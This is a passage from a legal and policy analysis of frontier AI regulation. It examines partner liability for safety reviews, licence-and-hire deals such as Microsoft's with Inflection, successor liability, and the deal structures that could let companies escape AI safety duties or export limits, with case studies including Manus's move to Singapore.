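The *Erika* case provides some evidence that the risk of liability does not make companies withdraw from safety checks. After Total's conviction, oil companies continued to inspect the tankers they hired, and in 2024 their shared inspection programme introduced a more detailed system. They had other reasons to inspect, since a spill is costly and embarrassing even for a company that owes no compensation. Frontier AI partners may have similar reasons, especially if they sell the model under their own brand. A partner that only rents out chips has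 less reputation at stake and could give up safety reviews more easily.

No one appears to have measured whether liability makes cloud companies or investors review AI models less. Liability gives them a reason to withdraw, but the evidence from other industries doesn't show that this usually outweighs the reasons to stay involved.

### The Cloud Company as a safety reviewer

The table applies each approach to three ways the Cloud Company could behave. Only section 324A and English negligence law could apply directly to an AI model. The other approaches are analogies that a legislature or court might borrow.

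| | It reviews the Lab's safety tests | It holds a veto over release and never uses it | It refuses to review anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bestfoods* | Safe unless its staff direct the testing or release | Safe | Safe |
| Section 324A | Liable if it was careless and the Lab relied on it | Probably safe unless it had undertaken to check | Safe |
| *Vedanta* and *Okpabi* | At risk if it helps to manage the testing | At risk if it publicly claims to supervise releases | Safe if it makes no such claim |
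| *Fleet Factors* | Monitoring alone is safe | At risk, because it could influence the release | At risk if it could still influence the release |
| 1996 Act | Safe unless it takes over safety decisions | Safe | Safe |

Refusing to review is the safest choice under every approach except *Fleet Factors*, which bases liability on the power a partner has, whether or not the partner uses it. The disadvantage of that test is that a partner can avoid liability only by giving up the power or leaving the deal. For the Lab, which depends on outside capital, that could mean losing the chips for its next model.

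The wording of a veto could matter a great deal. A contract can require the Cloud Company to approve each release or only allow it to object, and either clause gives it the same power to stop a dangerous model. Approving a release is an act, so victims can question how carefully the company read the test results. If it only has a right to object, it can stay silent and argue that it did nothing. A right to object therefore carries less legal risk, but it also gives the company less reason to check the results.

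A partner that knows about a danger, says nothing and still supplies chips for the launch could face an aiding-and-abetting claim like the one in *Garcia*. Some courts also treat a company as knowing a fact if it strongly suspected the fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. Refusing to open a worrying report is therefore riskier than never agreeing to receive reports.

Stopping a review can also be riskier than never starting one. If the Lab has come to depend on the Cloud Company's testers, withdrawing them without warning could leave the model less well tested than if the testers had never been involved. The Cloud Company would need to warn the Lab and give it time to replace them.

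### Protecting careful oversight

Legislators could reduce the incentive to avoid involvement in safety decisions with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The 1996 Act gives lenders this kind of protection. An AI version could provide that a partner does not become liable just because it reads test results, demands more tests or delays a release.

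Florida already has a similar rule for workplace safety, which generally prevents workers from suing their employer's workplace-injury insurer over careless safety inspections. The usual argument for such rules is that insurers would otherwise inspect less. But an injured worker can still claim compensation through the employer's insurance. Someone harmed by the Lab's model might have no comparable source of money if the Lab could not pay, so a full exemption for the Cloud Company would cost victims more than Florida's rule costs workers.

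A common objection to safe harbours is that they reward partners for following a procedure, even if it does little for safety. A partner could hold a meeting before every launch and keep minutes, but never object to anything. The *Erika* had valid certificates from an Italian ship-inspection society when it sank, and the French courts held that society liable too. If an AI law protected any partner that could produce a record of a review, some partners would focus on producing the record rather than on reviewing the model carefully.

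*Bestfoods* gives this objection some support. It protects ordinary oversight by parent companies but doesn't require it, and factories spent less on prevention after the ruling. A safe harbour that covered only careful reviews would give partners more reason to do them properly. But courts would then have to decide what counted as careful, and a partner couldn't be sure it was protected until after a lawsuit. Published testing standards would reduce this uncertainty, although a test that is adequate for one model may miss the dangers of the next.

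A narrower safe harbour could protect a partner that asked for more tests or delayed a launch, but not one that pressed the Lab to shorten its testing or release a model despite a bad result. This would remove the legal risk from the interventions most likely to help, and courts would not have to judge the quality of every review. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a partner that insisted on extra cybersecurity tests but agreed to drop the biological ones to meet the launch date. The rule would also give an indifferent partner no reason to start reviewing safety, so legislators who wanted it to do so would need to add a separate duty to review.

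## Who carries the duties after a lab's leading staff and a licence move to another company?

In a licence-and-hire deal, the people who built a model move to another company, but the legal duties for the model usually stay with the original company. American frontier AI laws place those duties on whoever trained the model, and the EU's AI Act places them on whoever put it on the market, neither of which changes when the staff leave. The original company can therefore owe the same duties as before with hardly anyone left who knows how to test, monitor or repair the model.

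### How a licence-and-hire deal works

The fullest public record concerns Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, a start-up that had built its own language models and a chatbot called Pi. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the British merger regulator, describes the main steps:

1. Inflection and its shareholders agreed, for a fee, not to sue Microsoft for hiring the staff. Microsoft's job offers depended on this agreement.
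2. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff individually. Almost the whole team moved, including two of the three founders.
3. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so that its new employees could keep using what they had developed.
4. It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
5. It lent some of the engineers back to Inflection for a transition period.

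The published decision leaves out the prices, but Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported a total of $650 million in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* divides this into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue, and adds that Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. The investors were paid much as they would have been in a sale, although nobody had bought the company.

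The legal form matters because the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify American regulators before mergers above a certain size. The threshold is $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The Act covers purchases of shares and assets, not hiring, and regulators have generally treated a licence as an asset purchase only if it is exclusive.

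### Four deals compared

| | Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $650 million | About $2.4 billion | $17 billion in Nvidia's accounts, $20 billion in press reports | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for a stake |
| Staff who moved | Almost all of about 70 | About 40 of 250 | About 90% | Offers to 109; founders stayed |
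| Non-exclusive licence to | All its model and chatbot technology | Some of its technology | Its chip technology | Its model-building software |
| The old product | Inflection kept Pi and later capped free use | Cognition bought it within days | Groq kept its cloud service | Poolside kept its business |
| Had the seller built large models? | Yes | None known to be of frontier size | No, it designed chips | Yes |

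Windsurf makes a coding tool that runs largely on other companies' models. Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* reports that Google took no stake in Windsurf when it hired the executives, and Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition* estimates that roughly 40 staff left with the founders. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought the product, the brand and the rest of the business. Other companies, such as Anthropic, developed most of the models that Windsurf's customers used, so Windsurf never held the developer's duties for those models and could not pass them on.

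Groq had no frontier model either, but Nvidia's accounts show what it paid for in their deal. Its *2026 Annual Report* records $2.5 billion for Groq's existing technology and $14.4 billion of goodwill, which it attributes mainly to the workforce and future development of the technology. Nvidia bought no shares, products or customer contracts. However, American accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business, so the deal counted as buying a business for accounting purposes. The Decoder's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal sure looks like an acquisition* gives the 90% figure for staff and reports that shareholders received about 85% of their money upfront.

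The Poolside deal is the most relevant of the four to frontier laws, because Nvidia offered jobs to people who had developed Poolside's Laguna models. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*, Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", and that Poolside would distribute the $6 billion to them by the end of 2027. Nvidia invested $1 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $12 billion, which implies a stake of about 8%. A stake of that size is far too small to make Nvidia an affiliate by itself.

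Avoiding merger notification can't be the only reason for this structure. In May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to pay roughly $100 million to license technology from Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). At that price, an ordinary purchase would also have been below the HSR threshold. Buyers may also choose this structure because it is faster, or because it lets them avoid taking on the seller's debts and unwanted products.

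### When hiring a team counts as a merger

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise is all or part of a business's activities. Microsoft told the competition regulator, the CMA, that it had acquired only "bare assets", which any company can get by hiring people and buying equipment. It said that each employee had decided individually whether to move, that no minimum number had to accept, and that Inflection still owned its products and technology.

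The CMA looked instead for "economic continuity" between Inflection's old business and the new work at Microsoft. It decided that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by acquiring the same people and technology separately, and that the extra value came from their having worked together at Inflection. The team had arrived with established projects, shared know-how and ways of working, and had continued developing consumer AI inside Microsoft.

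The CMA considered that acquiring a team with relevant know-how could amount to a merger even without a licence. Its reasoning, which also bears on safety, was that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless people with the right expertise keep developing it, so the team is the core of the business. Inflection needed some of its former engineers back to help their replacements.

A deal must also be large enough for the CMA to review it. Inflection's UK revenue was too low, so the CMA used a test that requires a combined share of at least 25% of some product or service. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft has material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI together had 60–70% of UK visits to the chatbot websites in the CMA's data, and Inflection added no more than 5%. A buyer without a popular chatbot could have hired the same team without meeting this test.

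On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection without conditions, because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had put little competitive pressure on its rivals. Microsoft kept the staff and the licence. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but dropped the matter that month after the member states that had requested an investigation withdrew their requests.

### The FTC's review

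In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine whether such deals were "an attempt to get around" merger review, Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported. The FTC can challenge a deal even if the companies did not have to notify the agency, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). It could also rewrite the notification rules or study the deals under section 6(b), the power it used to examine the cloud partnerships.

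Existing rules may already cover some of these deals. In a March letter to Nvidia about Groq, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) cited a regulation under which the authorities disregard any device used to avoid notification and judge a deal by its substance. They also argued that the licence would be worth much less to other companies now that Groq's key employees worked for Nvidia. A week later, the FTC's top antitrust official said that such deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The FTC would have to prove something close to that under the regulation.

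The review has had few visible results. MLex (2026) reported that in June the FTC was still seeking public comments on whether its notification rules adequately covered these deals. The FTC does not appear to have challenged any of the four in court. Even if a court fined the buyer or undid part of the deal, that would not make the buyer responsible for the safety of the seller's model.

### What the seller still owes

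No seller in the table is known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the American threshold. Inflection reported using about a tenth of that, 10^25, for its 2023 model, Inflection-2. Regulators have therefore not had to apply the state laws to such a deal, but the laws' wording makes the likely result fairly clear.

Suppose the Cloud Company pays the Lab $3 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hires 180 of its 200 staff, including everyone who tested the model. The Lab trained the model, so it is still the frontier developer. In California it must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. But a company without a monitoring team will discover fewer incidents, and a small developer has no duty to keep such a team.

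The licence fee could give the Lab heavier duties just when it is least able to carry them out. If the $3 billion counts as revenue, the Lab will pass the $500 million threshold and become a large frontier developer in the following calendar year. Its remaining 20 employees would have to write and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. A year later, with only its ordinary revenue, the Lab would return to the lighter duties.

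In the EU, the Lab would remain the provider of any version it had put on the market, and the AI Office could order it to reduce the model's risks or withdraw the model. After losing its leading staff, the Lab may be able to shut the model down but not repair it, because a few people can switch off the servers, but removing a dangerous ability takes engineers and computing power. Shutting down the Lab's own version would not affect a copy that the buyer holds.

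Under New York's original RAISE Act, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model to another company and kept none, that company took over the duties. A non-exclusive licence would not have met this condition, because the developer keeps its rights. The definition that New York later copied from California has no such rule.

### What the buyer takes on

The Cloud Company would have no duties under the frontier laws for the old model, which would still be running on the Lab's servers. It could still be liable for work it chose to do. If it lent engineers back to the Lab, as Microsoft did to Inflection, and they agreed to monitor the model but did so carelessly, anyone physically harmed as a result might be able to sue the Cloud Company under section 324A.

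If the licence gave the Cloud Company its own copy of the weights, it could run that copy unchanged without becoming the model's developer or provider. Its main risk would be product liability for supplying the model to customers, although heavy retraining could still make it a provider under the EU's one-third threshold.

Responsibility for a successor model is simpler to assign. If the former Lab staff train a new frontier model at the Cloud Company, the Cloud Company is its developer and has all of a developer's duties, but only for that model. The staff's know-how may greatly reduce the computing power needed for training, and it doesn't count as training compute itself, so a successor built with the same methods could be as capable as the earlier model and still fall below the compute threshold.

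The staff also bring knowledge of the old model's faults. If they found at the Lab that the model encouraged suicidal users, and its successor did the same, the Cloud Company would find it hard to argue that nobody there could have foreseen the danger. Garcia made a similar argument about Google's early research and Character.AI. The frontier laws don't require the staff's new employer to warn the Lab's remaining team about a fault in the old model.

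### Successor liability

Someone harmed by the Lab's old model might try to sue the Cloud Company as the Lab's successor. American courts start from the rule that a company that buys another's assets does not take on its liabilities. They usually recognise four exceptions:

- The buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, expressly or by implication.
- The deal was a merger in all but name, known as a de facto merger.
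- The buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller.
- The companies made the deal fraudulently, to escape liability.

The mere continuation test is meant for a company that closes and reopens under another name. In New York the old company must have ceased to exist, as the state's highest court held in *Schumacher v. Richards Shear* (1983). California courts consider whether the buyer failed to pay an adequate price that was available to the seller's creditors, and whether the same people were officers, directors or shareholders of both companies. In later decisions, the courts treat the inadequate price as essential. Before finding a de facto merger, courts usually want to see that the seller's shareholders became shareholders of the buyer and that the seller closed down soon afterwards.

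A licence-and-hire deal fits these tests badly. The buyer may not have bought any assets, the seller survives, and its investors receive a large sum in cash instead of the buyer's shares. The CMA's finding of economic continuity would not help a victim much, because it concerned whether Inflection's work continued at Microsoft. An American court would mostly consider who owned the two companies, what the buyer paid and whether the seller still existed, so almost an entire team can move without meeting the mere continuation test.

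If the Lab passed $2.9 billion of its licence fee to investors and then could not pay a $1 billion judgment, the victim's best argument against the Cloud Company may be that the price was never really available to creditors. The Cloud Company would answer that it had paid in full and did not decide how the Lab spent the money. The victim might do better to pursue the investors, because creditors can sometimes recover payouts that left a company unable to meet its debts. Recovery is harder if the harm happens years after the payout.

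California also has an exception for product lines. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a company had bought a ladder maker's factory, designs and name, kept its staff and continued to make the same ladders. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable for a defective ladder that the old company had made, partly because the old company had dissolved and the victim could not sue it. Most states reject this rule. Where it applies, it fits Cognition's purchase of Windsurf's product and brand much better than Google's hiring of Windsurf's engineers.

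Under US labour law, the duty to bargain with a union can follow the workforce to a new company. In *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), a new company had bought a closed textile plant's equipment and hired mostly the plant's former workers. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain with the workers' union, although it was not the old company under another name. The state frontier AI laws have no comparable rule for a buyer that hires most of a model's developers.

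### What happened to safety staff and commitments

There is very little evidence about safety staffing after these deals. The CMA's published decision omits how many people left Inflection and does not identify any safety staff. Press reports on Windsurf and Groq focus on founders and payouts. Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia what share of Groq's workforce it would hire and in what roles, but their questions concerned competition. It is therefore impossible to tell whether safety staff are more likely than others to leave, or whether sellers replace them.

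The law firm Torys (2026) says the start-ups left behind are often "hollowed-out entities" without the people or leadership to compete. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement, and Groq is a partial exception. Six months after the deal, Groq confirmed that it had raised $650 million to rebuild as a cloud service, according to The Next Web's *Groq's $650M raise*. But it was on its second chief executive since the founder left, an interim appointee, according to another Next Web article.

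Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. In May 2024, two months after most of its team had left, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish a framework for managing severe risks by February 2025. Microsoft, which had also signed, published one that month. Inflection was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks the research group METR had counted by the end of 2025.

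The reason may be that Inflection saw little need for a framework, rather than that it lost its staff. Its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch in November 2024 that the company had stopped trying to build next-generation models. But its existing models were still available to customers, and the company appears to have delivered less than it promised.

How a deal treats the remaining employees could also affect the old model. Most of Windsurf's staff stayed behind, and those who had joined in the previous year reportedly received nothing from Google's payment, according to Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*. Cognition then bought Windsurf and promised that every employee would share financially in the deal. Without such an offer, the people best placed to maintain a model have good reason to leave.

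### The case for these deals

The strongest argument for licence-and-hire deals is that people should be free to change jobs. California refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival, and the FTC has opposed many of them. Microsoft told the CMA that hiring from other companies was an important part of a free labour market. A law that made employers responsible for models their new engineers had worked on elsewhere could discourage them from hiring experienced safety researchers, including those leaving a lab because they thought it was careless.

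These deals can also preserve part of a failing start-up. Inflection had failed to build or keep a large audience for Pi, and the CMA expected it to have great difficulty winning customers from rivals. If it had run out of money, its investors might have lost most of their stakes, and there might have been nobody left to run Pi. Under the deal, Inflection kept operating, and its former team gained the resources of a much larger company. That may have improved the safety of future models.

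If Microsoft had bought Inflection, the team would have had the same resources, and the old model would have stayed in the same corporate group as the people who understood it. But Microsoft told the CMA that buying the company was not an option, because it already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot or Pi's users. If such a buyer had a duty to look after the old model, the buyer might close it down, or hire a few of the engineers and pay the start-up nothing.

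## Where can companies avoid safety duties by the way they structure a deal?

In a licence-and-hire deal, one company licenses another's model and hires away its staff, which can leave the model's safety duties with a company that no longer has the people to carry them out. Companies can also arrange a deal so that a duty falls on a smaller partner or never arises. Most of these gaps are still theoretical. No lab is known to have escaped an AI safety law in this way, and the largest labs are far above the revenue threshold on their own.

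In the table, "possible" means that the wording of the law seems to allow the structure, but there is no known example.

| Structure | Test it avoids | Seen so far? | Rule that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large non-voting stake | Control, which decides whose revenue counts | Yes, but at labs already above $500 million | Presume control above a set share of equity |
| Training in a company with little revenue | The $500 million revenue test | Possible | Count spending on AI development |
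| Revenue that arrives just after the year ends | The same test, which uses last year's revenue | Possible | Count the latest 12 months |
| One company pretrains and another finishes | The compute threshold | Yes, but not to avoid a duty | Count all the compute behind the weights |
| Training under contract | "Trained, or initiated the training of" | Possible | Cover whoever sets the objectives |
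| Distilling a large model into a small one | The compute threshold | Yes, mainly to cut running costs | Cover models distilled from frontier models |
| Excluding a market on paper | The law's territorial reach | Yes | Require the company to enforce the exclusion |
| Renting chips through a foreign subsidiary | The export licence for chips | Yes, before November 2026 | Look through to the parent and add up all rentals |
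| Indemnity | None, because only the cost moves | Yes, routinely | Ban cover for fines and require insurance |

### Keeping revenue out of the count

A rich company can't avoid the state laws' heavier duties by training a model in a subsidiary, because the subsidiary has to add its parent's revenue to its own. To avoid those duties, the parent would have to give up control, but it could keep most of the profits. Even if the Cloud Company raised its non-voting stake in the Lab from 40% to 90%, its $100 billion of revenue would count toward the Lab's total only if a court found that it controlled the Lab by means other than votes.

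SB 53 sets no percentage, so the Lab can't be sure what a court would decide. The law firm Steptoe describes a developer's affiliates as "potentially including major investors". If that is right, the Lab could already be a large frontier developer.

Several rich companies could also share a lab so that none of them controls it. Suppose three companies with revenue of $50 billion each own equal shares of a new lab, and each appoints a third of its board. The lab trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP before it has sold anything. The lab would probably have only the lighter duties, despite its owners' combined revenue of $150 billion. Regulators in New York and Illinois could argue that the owners initiated the training as a group "acting in concert", which would make the whole group the developer, but California's SB 53 does not contain that phrase.

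A lab can delay the heavier duties by booking revenue later, because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year. Suppose a lab earns $300 million in 2026 and is about to receive a $3 billion licence fee. If it books the fee on 31 December 2026, it has the heavier duties throughout 2027. If it books the fee a day later, those duties begin in January 2028, and it may have released several models by then. Fast growth can cause the same delay, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether a lab had timed its revenue to avoid the duties. Counting the latest 12 months would shorten the delay, but a lab's duties could then change in the middle of a release.

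### Dividing or shrinking the training

Suppose one company pretrains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and sells the weights to another, which adds 6×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The finished model has taken 1.5×10^26 FLOP, but neither company has used 10^26 on its own. If a court adds the two amounts together, the second company is a frontier developer. If it doesn't, there may be no frontier developer. New York and Illinois could again treat the two companies as one developer if the companies had planned the split together.

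The EU's one-third rule easily covers this example, because the second company used two-thirds as much compute as the first. The rule is harder to apply to a longer chain, because three companies could each add 30% of the original compute, one after another, and nearly double the total without any of them passing one-third. That threshold is only an indicator, however.

Cursor's work on Kimi is a real example of divided training, but by the rough calculation given earlier, the two companies' combined compute was below the American threshold. Cursor also had an obvious commercial reason to start from published weights. A rule that counted all the compute behind a model would need to set a minimum for the later company's own compute, as SB 1047 did.

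A company that orders a model could try to avoid having "initiated" its training. Suppose a retailer with revenue of $80 billion pays a contractor $400 million for a model that takes 2×10^26 FLOP to train. Their contract lets the contractor decide when to start the run and describes the retailer as buying a licence. The contractor could then count as the only developer. If it earns $50 million from other customers, its total revenue of $450 million is still below the revenue threshold.

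DWT reads New York's law as excluding companies that only license or host other developers' models, which would help the retailer avoid safety duties there. In the EU, the retailer would be the provider if it sold the model under its own name. In America, Ball's definition would cover the retailer if it set the training objectives and directed the release.

A company can use distillation to get below the compute threshold without a partner's cooperation. Suppose it trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of a frontier model's answers. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 6.3×10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of the American threshold of 10^26. Generating the answers takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or another 3×10^25 FLOP if the frontier model has a trillion parameters. Counting that compute would put the small model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but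 still well below the American one.

Companies already distil models openly. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained on answers from its much larger R1. Companies have a reason to do this even if they aren't trying to avoid a law, because small models are cheaper to run.

Better training methods can also make a model more capable without using more compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A distillation rule would therefore close only part of the gap, because a lab that found a more efficient way to train could stay below 10^26 without distilling another company's model.

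### Leaving a market or renting abroad

A lab can try to avoid a law by keeping its model out of the territory the law covers. Meta did something similar in 2024, when its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 gave no rights to companies based in the EU. But the licence let Europeans use products that other companies had built on those models. Because the models could still reach the EU that way, such an exclusion might not be clear enough under the Commission's later guidelines to avoid the AI Act's duties. Those duties did not yet apply to these models in 2024, so Meta was not avoiding them.

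The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A lab could try to avoid the law by training in Texas and blocking customers in New York, but a single reseller with a New York client might bring the model back under it. SB 53 has no matching limit. A rule that required labs to enforce their exclusions would have to accept that some excluded users will get through, because users can disguise their location.

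Companies used to avoid chip export controls by renting chips abroad through a subsidiary. The November 2026 export rule closes much of this gap by basing the restrictions on where the customer's ultimate parent is located. But the volume limit applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so a Chinese company's subsidiary could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, staying below the limit of about 760 at each.

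Together, those 7,000 chips would need nearly 14 months to perform 10^26 operations. But a single training run needs fast connections between the chips, which would probably turn the sites into "linked data centers" and put them over the limit. The method is therefore better suited to many small experiments than to training one frontier model. BIS could stop the method by adding up a customer's rentals across all suppliers, but the suppliers would have to tell the government who their customers are.

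### Moving the cost by contract

Software contracts routinely include indemnities, in which one company promises to pay another's losses. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to pay certain copyright claims against business customers of its Copilot products. An indemnity doesn't change who has to write a safety framework or report an incident, and it doesn't stop a victim from suing the company that caused the harm.

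A promise to cover another company's losses is worth only what the company making it can pay. If a court ordered the Cloud Company to pay $1 billion and the Lab had promised to cover it but could raise only $200 million, the Cloud Company would have to pay the other $800 million itself. A promise in the other direction could do more harm to safety, because the Lab would have less reason to comply with its safety duties if the Cloud Company had agreed to pay the Lab's fines.

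New York's law lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a particular harm. That argument could help in a lawsuit, but the developer would still have to file its reports.

Unlike other contracts, a contract with the federal government can remove the duty itself. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If an agency bought a model and required the developer to keep its test results secret, the developer could argue that it no longer had to publish a summary of them. The exception probably exists to avoid conflict with federal authority, but it also gives a developer and an agency some room to exempt the developer by contract.

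### How many labs are in the gap today?

The revenue gap matters only if a lab has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP while earning less than $500 million. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP. Only two of its estimates were above 10^26 FLOP, 4.6×10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4, and Epoch called the Claude estimate speculative. Epoch later estimated that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

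| Developer | Largest estimate in Epoch's data, in FLOP | Above $500 million in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 5×10^26 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1.5×10^26, speculative | Yes |
| OpenAI | 6.4×10^25, with no figure for some later models | Yes |
| Meta | 5.2×10^25 | Yes |
| Google | 5×10^25, with no figure for later models | Yes |
| Z.ai, a Chinese lab | 3.6×10^25 | No |
| Mistral, a French lab | 2.1×10^25 | Probably not |

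On these figures, no lab is above the compute threshold and below the revenue threshold. The true number could be higher, because the detailed list stops in mid-2025 and Epoch AI has projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even its confident estimates can also be wrong by a factor of three. An error of that size would put Z.ai's model at 1.1×10^26, just above the threshold.

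The cost of developing a frontier model limits how many labs can be in this position. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, but labs use most of their computing for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on final training runs. At that ratio, a lab would spend about $1.4 billion to produce its first frontier model, although one that copied others' methods could spend much less. Few companies can raise that much while earning less than $500 million. There are probably a handful of such labs at most, either well-funded American start-ups or Chinese labs whose newest models have no public compute estimate.

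xAI came close when it released Grok-3 in February 2025. It was less than two years old, and its own revenue in 2024 was probably well below $500 million. SB 53 was not yet law. Had it been in force, xAI would still have been a large developer, because Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, whose revenue was several times the threshold. The affiliate test works well when one person openly controls both companies.

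A lab in the gap would still have the lighter duties, but the fines in California and the other two states would not apply to it, so it could ignore those duties at little direct cost. SB 53 does protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, whatever the developer's size.

### Manus moves to Singapore

The best-documented case of an AI company restructuring around government rules involves investment and export law rather than safety law. The case concerns Manus, an AI agent that carries out complex tasks with little supervision. When Manus launched in March 2025, its parent company, Butterfly Effect, was based in Beijing and Wuhan. BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* reports that the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark put in $75 million in April 2025, which led to an inquiry by the US Treasury.

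American rules ban some investments in Chinese AI companies and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. The law firm Proskauer identified two issues in the inquiry. One was whether Manus developed its own models or built on other companies' models. The other was whether Manus was a Chinese company, given that its parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

Benchmark reportedly relied on both arguments when it decided not to notify the Treasury. The Cayman argument was weak. Clyde & Co's *U.S. Issues Final Rules Regulating U.S. Outbound Investments* (2024), a law firm's guide with later material on Manus, explains that the rules clearly cover Chinese subsidiaries of offshore holding companies. The argument about models was stronger, and it would also work under the frontier AI laws, since a company that builds an agent on someone else's model is not that model's developer.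 The Treasury does not appear to have announced a result.

In July 2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its team in China from 120 people to 40. It also reportedly blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website and probably transferred its intellectual property to Singaporean companies, according to *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) by the law firm Withers. Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Meta said no Chinese owners would remain.

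China requires a foreign buyer to apply for a security review before it acquires more than half of a company in certain sensitive sectors. The rule also covers a buyer that would gain influence over such a company's operations, staff, finances or technology, even without legal control. Meta and Manus did not apply. According to Withers, the rule sets no specific penalty for failing to apply, and most foreign investors saw little benefit in doing so.

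On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the companies to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. Its statement was one line long (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*), so any account of its reasons is partly guesswork. Commentators believe officials disregarded Manus's registration in Singapore because the core technology and the research team had come from China. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country since March.

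At the time, Gordon thought it was unclear how Meta could unwind the purchase (*China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its internal data systems, according to *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026). *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Manus's early investors planned to buy it back for $2 billion and that the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

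In August Manus announced that it was independent again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026). Two months later its parent had raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

Moving to Singapore therefore did not protect the sale, but the remedy came late. Manus's staff had reportedly worked in Meta's Singapore offices, and no order could undo what either team had learned. It is also unclear how far Manus moved to avoid the rules, since a base in Singapore makes it easier to raise foreign money and win foreign customers. China probably succeeded as much because it had power over the founders as because its test was broad. A safety regulator in California could also disregard where a company is registered, but it could not stop the founders from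 leaving the state.

### Why most of these deals aren't evasion

Nearly every structure in the table has an ordinary commercial use. A lab may sell non-voting shares to stay independent, and an investor may accept them because voting shares could lead to a merger review. Companies rent chips because they can't buy enough. If two companies would have made the same deal without any safety law, it is hard to accuse them of evading one.

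Legislators also left some of the gaps deliberately. SB 53's opening findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and an acknowledgement that those companies' models may need further legislation. New York's switch to a revenue test also means that fewer developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A lab with revenue of $400 million may be exactly the kind of company that legislators wanted to spare. Sparing a lab is harder to justify if it has used investors' money to train one of the largest models in the world, because its revenue is small but it is not behind the frontier.

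The labs with the most capable American models already have the heavier duties, so a broad anti-avoidance rule would bring few additional models under them at present. It would also give every investor in a smaller lab a reason to get legal advice. The rule would be more useful if training became cheap enough for many low-revenue labs to exceed 10^26 operations.

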